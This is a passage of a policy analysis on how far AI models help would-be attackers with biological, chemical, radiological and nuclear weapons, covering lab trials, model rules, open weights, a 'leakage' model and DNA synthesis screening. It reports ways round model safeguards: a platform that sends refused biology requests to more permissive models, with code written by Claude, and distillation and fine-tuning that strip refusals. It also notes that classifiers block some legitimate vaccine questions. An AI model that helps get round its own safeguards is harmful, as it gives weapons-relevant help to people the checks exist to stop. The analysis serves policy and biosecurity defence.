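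If all 60 had received good advice and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is an upper limit, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions. The trial is still the best laboratory evidence, but it is a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

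### Why a high score may not carry over to the bench

Experts write the test questions and include the technical terms and relevant details. Novices may not know which details are relevant. They also can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one, and Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI seems to help trained researchers more. In their trial, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. The group with AI and the group without it both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by copying than by reading. By the end, the people with AI had become less confident in it, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

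Tests also pose tidier problems than laboratory work does. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, while many existing tests use images selected for scientific papers. In September 2026 the company Gamow Labs ran a more realistic test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agent met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the ranking of the agents means little, but all of them had trouble choosing the next experiment.

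An attacker would also need a suitable laboratory, and virologists quoted by Ho and Berg point out that these are expensive and hard to assemble without anyone noticing. Active Site gave its participants one. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on these tests is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, which seems right.

Some biologists think people take too much comfort from this. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Active Site's trial gives them some support. More than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the central sequence, even though the laboratory was stocked for it.

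Automation could make manual skill less of a barrier to building biological weapons. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. Someone using such a laboratory needs much less manual skill. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired it. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells.

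Showing convincingly that test scores predict practical success would require another laboratory trial, preferably one that compares several AI models with different VCT scores. If participants succeeded more often with higher-scoring models, the test would be a useful warning. If 6.6 per cent of people finish without AI, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 630 participants, four times as many as Active Site had. The trial should also include people with some laboratory experience, who may gain more from AI.

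AI may increase the risk of an outbreak by less than it increases novices' success in the lab. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One reason to expect less than a fivefold rise is that some of these outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who don't need AI's help.

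### What design tools have done so far

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that tools built for one job still beat large general-purpose models at that job. It cites a comparison published in November 2025 in which general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity. Further training may close that gap.

The most striking result in 2026 was the first set of working viral genomes designed by an AI system. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. Researchers at the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, used a model trained on trillions of letters of DNA, much as a chatbot is trained on text. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how they had the model write complete genomes using a well-studied bacteriophage as a template, then built the most promising ones and put them into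 bacteria, where new virus particles multiplied. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in late summer 2026.

CAI's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026) is a typical headline. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, disputes that the viruses are brand new. The post compares the work to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the opening line, and then announcing that it can write poetry. In eukaryote's view, the model mostly learned one virus and produced variations on it.

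The two accounts are compatible. Producing a whole genome that works is an achievement, because a virus needs all of its genes to function together and most random changes do harm. But staying near a known virus makes the problem far easier, and, as Igiogbe points out, a working design doesn't show that anyone understands why it works. The researchers could also test their designs quickly and safely by checking whether the bacteriophage multiplied in a dish of bacteria, but no such test can show how a virus would spread through a human population. The step from this result to a designed human epidemic is therefore large, and even this result came from experts with an excellent laboratory.

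For now, design tools matter mainly to skilled groups and states. Small improvements could still be important because they would affect the worst outcomes, as in Righetti's scenario with a more dangerous virus. No controlled experiment has measured how likely today's design tools are to help an attacker find such a virus, and it's hard to think of an ethical experiment that could.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

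There is much less evidence about what AI assistance adds for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than for biological ones. AI companies' safety policies usually mention all four, but most of the testing is on biology. When Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a rule that covered all four, mainly because of the model's ability in biology.

Published results can also be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic's threshold for serious concern in one trial was five times the score that people got with only the internet. That score was 25 per cent, so reaching the threshold would take 125 per cent, which is impossible unless the scale went above 100. Anthropic didn't explain whether it did. Ho and Berg examined eight companies in June 2025, and four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether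 they tested for biological risk.

The study by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is a rare attempt to treat all four weapons alike. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science. Each wrote a plan for an attack with one kind of weapon, playing a character with a fixed budget: a lone attacker with $7,500 for three of the weapons, and a smuggler with $75,000 for the nuclear one. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. (The paper puts the number of experts at 67 in one place, and the counts elsewhere add up to 78.)

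An improvement counted as "material" uplift if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Plans where the AI's teaching was at expert level | Graders' estimate that a plan with AI would cause at least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
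| Biological | No | 19% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | Not assessed |

The chemical row is further evidence that the quality of an answer is a poor measure of uplift. Experts thought the AI's teaching was at their own level in 69 per cent of the chemical plans, yet the plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. The percentages in the last column are not reliable forecasts, because nobody has ever carried out a radiological attack on that scale and nobody acted on any of these plans. Amazon retrained the model and added filters before release, and Gupta and colleagues report that it then no longer exceeded the thresholds.

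**Chemical weapons.** In 2022 scientists at a small US drug company reported that their software, when they had it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. They made none of them. The result caused alarm, but a shortage of poisons has never held chemical attackers back. Aum Shinrikyo used a compound that had been known for decades and still struggled to make and spread it. An AI system that helped with production would be more worrying than one that proposes new molecules, and Hersman and Nelson warn that virology tests could miss it. No one has published a laboratory trial for chemistry comparable to Active Site's.

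**Radiological weapons.** Only one study found uplift, which was in written plans, and the company later changed the model. One possible reason for the uplift is that fewer people know much about radiation, so a chatbot can add more to what a novice would find alone, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this. An attacker with a better plan still needs a strong radioactive source, which has to come from a hospital, factory or other licensed owner, and the uplift adds little to the risk of catastrophe.

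**Nuclear weapons.** The Amazon study found no material uplift, but its nuclear task covered only obtaining nuclear material and moving it across a border, not building a weapon. Governments keep secret most of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about weapon design. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for the company, but the detailed results aren't public.

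There are still good reasons to think that AI adds little for a small group. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and they came up with a credible design. The knowledge has been within reach of capable people for 60 years, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. What stopped everyone else, apart from choice and outside pressure, was fissile material. Producing it requires large, specialised plants that take years to build, use equipment that governments control, and are difficult to hide. AI might help a state run such a plant more efficiently, which is a problem for inspectors more than for police. (The use of AI in decisions to launch existing weapons is a separate danger.)

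### The four weapons compared

| Weapon | Evidence on AI uplift | Strength of that evidence | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Large gains on written tests; small and uncertain gains for novices in one laboratory trial; working AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria | Moderate for novices with 2025 models, weak for newer models and for experts | Practical skill, a suitable laboratory and some of the materials |
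| Chemical | No material uplift in one study of written plans | Weak | Making, handling and spreading enough |
| Radiological | Material uplift in the same study, before the company changed the model | Weak | Obtaining a strong source |
| Nuclear | No material uplift in the same study, which left out building a weapon | Very weak on design, though the case for the obstacle is strong | Fissile material |

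Of these obstacles, better AI models can most directly reduce the lack of practical skill. The risk from nuclear and radiological weapons depends much more on who guards and sells the materials than on how well an AI model explains the physics.

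## Rules on AI models and the effect of one unprotected model

Rules on AI models are meant to stop the models from making up for most would-be attackers' lack of practical skill. They work only if an attacker can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, so it's hard to judge one country's rules without knowing what developers in other countries release.

### What the rules ask of a developer

A developer usually starts by testing a model for dangerous abilities, with virology questions or planning exercises like those described above. A model that scores above some threshold needs safeguards. The developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block it if it looks like weapons work. Staff can then investigate the account. For its more capable models, Anthropic also lists access controls, rewards for outsiders who find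 weaknesses, and security for the weights.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, where no classifier screens the exchanges and no company can close the account. Protecting the weights from theft is therefore a safeguard. A developer can also limit release, for example by offering a model's riskiest abilities only to users it has checked.

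A company that publishes its weights gives up most of these tools. It can still test the model and train it to refuse, but it can't watch what users do or recall the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strictest law. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must test it, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which includes CBRN weapons among the risks to assess, helps developers show that they comply. The duties also cover open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos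 and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code describes misuse as hard to monitor after release and so concentrates, for these models, on safeguards before release and on warning later users about the risks.

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements to oversee AI models. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some voluntary oversight has since returned. In May 2026 a government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed,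 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

An executive order on 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). By August the government had a framework that lets it review such models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules were not public.

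On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to set up "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by outsiders and supervision by independent board members. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its only mention of law is a vague reference to possible future rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, objects that companies still decide for themselves what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

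American states have gone further than the federal government. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

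China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they mostly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A national framework from September 2025 lists the spread of knowledge about CBRN weapons as a risk, but it is only guidance. Neither the rules nor the framework requires developers to test for weapons-related abilities before publishing a model's weights. This gap matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

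Company policies fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds in advance and call for stronger safeguards on a model that crosses one. These policies don't always require the company to hold a model back until the safeguards are ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally pause or withhold a model in that situation, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some other companies promise even less. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

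Governance of AI models is partial by the four tests, because some capable developers face binding rules on weapons-related risks while others with similar models face none.

### Why one exception matters so much

Suppose ten companies have models that could help someone make a virus, and nine of them adopt strict safeguards. This would remove nine tenths of the added danger only if attackers picked a model at random. They can instead choose the unprotected model, which can serve any number of them. The safety of the whole group therefore depends on the least protected model that is capable enough to help, even if hardly anyone else uses it.

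Leakage, L, measures how much protection is lost in this way. It is the share of the risk removed by full control that returns because attackers can turn to an uncontrolled model or supplier. Full control here means that every capable model has working safeguards. It removes an amount of risk equal to the risk without control minus the risk under full control. Partial governance gives a share L of that amount back, so:

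risk under partial governance = risk under full control + L × (risk without control − risk under full control)

At L = 0, partial rules work as well as universal ones. At L = 1 they achieve nothing.

Righetti puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without the AI capabilities and 1.05 per cent with them. As an illustration, the first figure can represent the risk under full control, although this overstates what control can achieve because no safeguard is perfect. The second can represent the risk without any control. The difference is 0.90 percentage points.

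- With L = 0.9, the risk under partial governance is 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.96 per cent a year.
- With L = 0.3, it is 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.42 per cent a year.

The same rules, signed by the same companies, would cut the risk by 9 per cent in one case and by 60 per cent in the other. Knowing how many developers have signed is not enough to tell which case applies.

L is roughly the share of would-be attackers who would switch to the unprotected model, multiplied by the share of the leading models' uplift that they would get from it. If both are 95 per cent, L is about 0.9. If 60 per cent would switch and they would get half the uplift, L is 0.3. This is an approximation because a model's usefulness to an attacker isn't always proportional to its quality. An attacker may be stuck on one problem that a model either solves or doesn't.

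### Do people switch?

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes five cases of people using the company's Claude models for biology that could support a weapons programme.

In one, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then had it send biology requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models instead. (Claude wrote much of the code for this.)

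This is a small example of leakage. The developer had already found out which model was unprotected, so the scientists didn't need to. It suggests that the share of people who switch to an unprotected model could be high even among those who know little about AI, provided someone sells them a convenient service.

Another case shows why L can still be well below 1. A researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The research continued, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined it to two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judges that the help they gave was mainly clerical.

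The safeguards let most of the work through in the remaining three cases. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on how certain viruses disable the immune system, in about an hour. Two researchers in state-supported programmes worked on toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A classifier can't reliably distinguish a drug project from a weapons project when both involve the same questions, and the company concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological help only to users it has checked.

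Five cases in nine months can't be turned into a meaningful annual rate. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable and novel, and it could only pick from the people it caught. Nobody knows how many others did similar work unnoticed or used another company's model, and people who run an open-weight model at home leave no record with any company. The people involved in the five cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm, so the cases also can't be counted as attempted attacks.

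Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some could have had harmful uses, but the company doesn't say how many. The search therefore can't replace Righetti's guess about how many lone attackers try each year. The cases are more relevant to states, since several of the users were skilled, had state backing and went to some trouble to get access to American models.

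### How far behind the open models are

Leakage also depends on how capable the unprotected model is, which for open-weight models depends on how far they trail the leading models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's October 2025 estimate, which used a broader index, was about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best public ones. These comparisons are all based on general abilities, and the gap in virology could be larger or smaller.

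Whatever the exact figure, rules can no longer restrict access to a good deal of AI capability. OpenAI's o3, which beat most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, came out in April 2025. Unless open-weight models trail by more than 20 months in virology, anyone can now download one that does as well. The models tested in Active Site's laboratory trial probably have open equivalents by now too, though those models gave novices no clear advantage in the trial.

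If open-weight models keep catching up, rules on the leading models delay access to dangerous abilities but don't prevent it. A delay still has value. Suppose a new ability adds 0.90 percentage points to the yearly risk, as in the example above, and the risk then stays level. Keeping the ability from attackers for six months avoids 0.45 percentage points of risk, once. Righetti values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year, so the delay would be worth about $50 billion. The estimate depends on disputed inputs, and with the lower rates of attempt in Righetti's appendix, the added risk and the value of the delay are both about a seventh as large.

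AI models keep improving, however, so rules can delay one new ability after another. If the added risk without control doubles every year and every attacker switches to the best open-weight model, the added risk under partial governance always equals the added risk without control m months earlier, where m is the lag. Leakage is then 2 to the power of −m/12.

| Lag of open-weight models | Leakage | Yearly risk, when the risk without control is 1.05% |
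|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.84 | 0.91% |
| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.79% |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 0.60% |
| 22 months | 0.28 | 0.40% |

On these assumptions, a leakage of 0.3 requires a lag of about 21 months, close to the top of Epoch's 2024 range, while a lag of under two months gives a leakage of 0.9. The doubling time is invented. If the risk grew more slowly, the same lag would reduce leakage less, because a model from six months ago would be nearly as dangerous as today's.

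The delay helps more if people use it to prepare. Six months is enough time to study a new ability in a protected model and warn companies that sell laboratory materials, but it's not much time to build vaccine factories or negotiate a treaty.

Rules on the leading developers can also fail to preserve the lag between their models and others, because other developers can use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is common and legitimate when the other model's owner agrees. Since February 2026, Anthropic has identified unauthorised distillation campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI companies. It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, and reports that Alibaba used the results in training its Qwen models, many of which have open weights. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from action against them,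 but it is well placed to measure the traffic, which went through its own systems.

Training a model on Claude's answers raises a concern about weapons because it can transfer dangerous abilities but not the safeguards around Claude. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could help with dangerous biology even when the answers contained little about the subject, because general reasoning ability is useful for nearly everything.

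### Safeguards inside an open model

Developers can try to build protection into the weights themselves, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues explain that users can cheaply undo this training by training the model further on new data. Some users do so by accident, because even harmless-looking changes can weaken refusals, and standard tests often miss the damage. Licence terms are also weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

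A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it in the first place. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with a fairly small model. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with long retraining on biological-threat text, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer. But the model could still use dangerous information it was given. Filtering therefore offers less protection against an attacker who already has the relevant papers, and that protection will probably weaken as models get better at reasoning about what they read. Filtering looks most useful against novices, who don't know what to look for.

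It also works only for developers who choose to do it.

### Restraint that depends on competitors

Even before Anthropic gave up its promise to hold models back unilaterally, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). The leakage formula gives a reason for this exception. Once an equally capable unprotected model exists, L is close to 1, so Anthropic's safeguards remove little risk, yet the company still loses customers because of them.

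Every company can reason this way. A developer that finds safeguards expensive can wait for the least careful competitor to release a model without them, then relax its own. Mengesha notes that the provision was transparent and responded to what others did, which is welcome, but that it relaxed a commitment without improving the response to the danger. The remaining safeguards may also be more useful than the provision implied. Some attackers won't switch to the unprotected model, out of habit or ignorance, and those who stay can reveal themselves, as the users in Anthropic's five cases did.

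Mengesha's broader criticism is that company policies concentrate on prevention and hardly address what companies would do together if prevention fails. Companies have little incentive to slow down, because everyone benefits when one does but the losses fall on that company alone. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies face similar uncertainty, because they disagree about which abilities are dangerous and don't know how their competitors would react.

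Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans in advance, stating what they will do if specific events occur. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and companies could post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Panjabi also wants triggers for action to be agreed in advance, and gives an example from 2023, when two people in a Cambodian village caught a dangerous animal influenza. Panjabi's team had already agreed to alert the president if there was sustained spread between people. The evidence didn't show sustained spread, so they waited. One of the triggers Panjabi now proposes for AI is evidence that someone without advanced biological training has used it to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Panjabi argues that detecting this requires independent testing before release.

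Such a registry would help most after something had gone wrong. To reduce leakage, the plans would have to cover competitors' releases as well as a company's own. For instance, companies could jointly commit to keeping safeguards in place for a fixed period after an unprotected model appears. Companies may resist this. Mengesha expects them to prefer vague policies, which leave them freer to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

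### The case for publishing weights

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before banning open weights above some level of ability, even though a ban would limit leakage. Outside researchers can examine and alter an open model in ways that no company allows with its closed models, and some safety research, such as the data-filtering experiment, needs that access. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone. Countries with no leading AI company get a capable system that a foreign supplier can't switch off.

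Open-weight models can also help defenders. Anthropic's strictest safeguards restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, including some from people developing vaccines. A researcher whose questions a classifier keeps blocking can continue the work with an open model.

The size of these benefits is hard to estimate. According to Özcan and colleagues, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America rose sharply. They also cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. But they acknowledge that few studies look at advanced open-weight models. Most of the projects on GitHub probably don't need a near-frontier model.

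Defenders of open release also argue that one more open model makes little difference when similar ones are already available. The leakage formula supports this if the new model is no more capable than the existing ones. The argument fails when a developer is the first to release a model with a more dangerous ability, which happens regularly because models keep improving.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access between fully open and fully closed models. Developers would publish less capable models freely, and more capable ones only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. As intermediate options, a developer could give vetted researchers access to the weights, or offer a model as a monitored service for some months and publish the weights only if no serious misuse was found. This would keep most of the benefits of open release, since few users need the most capable model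 on the day it appears.

As with every other rule on models, a developer who ignores tiers can undo much of the protection. Tiers could still provide extra time if the developers closest to the frontier accepted them. On the assumptions in the table, lengthening the lag from six months to twelve would cut leakage from 0.71 to 0.50 and the yearly risk from 0.79 to 0.60 per cent. Most of that gain would have to come from Chinese companies, because they publish the best open-weight models and no European or American rule can stop them.

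## Controls on materials and equipment across borders

Copying a published AI model costs almost nothing and can be done without anyone else knowing. Weapons materials are harder to get, however good an attacker's advice is, because someone has to make, sell, ship and store them, and any of these people can refuse, ask questions or call the police. Even a sale that raises no suspicion leaves records. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 15 years in prison for selling Iraq chemicals that went into its weapons in the 1980s. The sentence came far too late to protect the people of Halabja, but knowing they could still face prison 20 years later gives traders a reason to avoid such sales that someone downloading a model doesn't have.

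These controls also become more valuable as knowledge spreads, as Righetti's model shows, because they work regardless of what people have learned. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that includes disrupting access to materials among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks.

### What a DNA seller checks

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make the sequence they specify and ship it to them. From each order, the seller learns who the customer is and which sequence they want, which is much more than a shop learns from selling a pipette.

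IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest case for using this information. Its authors are at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening and so has a stake in the conclusion. They and research partners compared DNA orders with more than 200 other points where someone could interrupt a biological attack, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous virus needs synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make it in gene-length pieces.

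New standards for screening customers who order synthetic nucleic acids largely agree, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. The seller confirms every customer's identity and compares every order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. For the minority of customers whose orders contain one, the seller also checks that they are legitimate users with a legitimate purpose.

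As of June 2026, no government had published a sufficiently detailed standard for what counts as a sequence of concern, so sellers had to decide for themselves and used different databases. An industry consortium has sorted over 1.1 million sequences by risk and offers this classification to regulators.

### Where screening is compulsory

Under a US policy introduced on 5 November 2026, anyone with federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the US standards agency, NIST, has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five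 years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and replaces a 2024 framework that let sellers vouch for their own screening.

The main gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A seller with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would require the commerce secretary to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Both bills will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

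Other governments are no further along. The shares of sellers in this table come from IFP, and most of the rest comes from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Share of the world's gene-length DNA sellers | Screening rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | No national rule; some large companies screen voluntarily |
| United States | 25% | Binding on buyers with federal life-science funding |
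| European Union | 11% | Proposed law for every seller, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Not given | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; the government calls mandatory screening a priority |

*India's DNA synthesis landscape* counts 31 companies in India that make custom DNA or RNA of any length, the third-highest number after the United States (111) and China (77). India requires licences for some exports but doesn't require sellers to screen domestic orders. New Zealand has a bill that would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

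Governance of synthetic DNA is partial, because none of these places yet requires every seller to screen. But rules on DNA reach further abroad than rules on AI models do, because sellers want to keep their customers. American buyers purchase roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell to Americans. One German company, for example, told IFP that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Companies that sell only within their own region don't face this pressure.

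### What partial screening achieves

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, hold an estimated 80 per cent of the world market. NTI's staff profile *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. Because an attacker can choose which company to order from, the relevant measure here is the share of sellers that screen. That share may be far below 80 per cent, since a few large companies can make most of the world's synthetic DNA while many small ones screen nothing.

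A small model shows how leakage, the protection lost to uncontrolled suppliers, depends on that share. Suppose an attacker can't tell which sellers screen and picks one at random. Let q be the chance that this seller screens and catches the order. Let s be the chance that getting caught ends the project, because the attacker gives up or the police step in. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually obtaining the material, P, is then the chance of success on this attempt plus the chance of getting caught, carrying on and succeeding later:

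P = (1 − q) + q × (1 − s) × P, which gives P = (1 − q) / (1 − q × (1 − s))

The table is based on illustrative assumptions that sellers who screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders and that half of the attackers whose orders they catch go no further.

| Share of sellers that screen | Attacker's chance of obtaining the material | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.88 |
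| 50% | 71% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 44% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 18% | 0 |

The first sellers to start screening reduce the risk very little. Going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage lowers the attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while going from 70 to 80 per cent lowers it by 10. IFP's paper reports the same pattern in a more detailed model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which patchy screening achieves almost nothing and the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent. Its target is for 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates that target and was published the day after the new US policy came out.

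The formula also shows why materials usually leak less than software. If getting caught had no consequences, s would be zero and P would be 1 unless coverage were perfect, because the attacker could keep trying. Someone looking for an unprotected AI model is in roughly that position. Someone buying materials has to spend money, wait for deliveries and give a name and address each time, and a single refusal can start an investigation.

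All of this assumes that attackers don't know which sellers screen. If they did, leakage would be close to 1 until nearly every seller took part. IFP treats this uncertainty as a goal in itself and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was sold, though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it. The comparison overstates the benefit of screening, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a tracker, whereas someone planning an attack may place only a few orders.

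The assumption that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders is also optimistic for now. A 2025 study suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion, and that some companies claiming to screen orders did so badly. IFP wants 90 per cent of sellers to pass realistic tests by 2030. Under the new US policy, NIST will test suppliers as well as their software.

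Nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, but that could be because screening deterred people or because nobody tried.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees each order. Few laboratories have one today, and the machines can make DNA only up to a limited length, but they are becoming more common and the length limit is rising. Oversight could shift to some of the machines' manufacturers, since there are far fewer manufacturers than laboratories.

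The US policy requires a newly sold machine to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, welcomed the policy but pointed out that it doesn't cover machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require them to. IFP similarly argues for acting early, because building screening into a new machine is much easier than adding it to thousands of old ones. According to IFP, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing the machines as of June 2026.

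### Access to live pathogens

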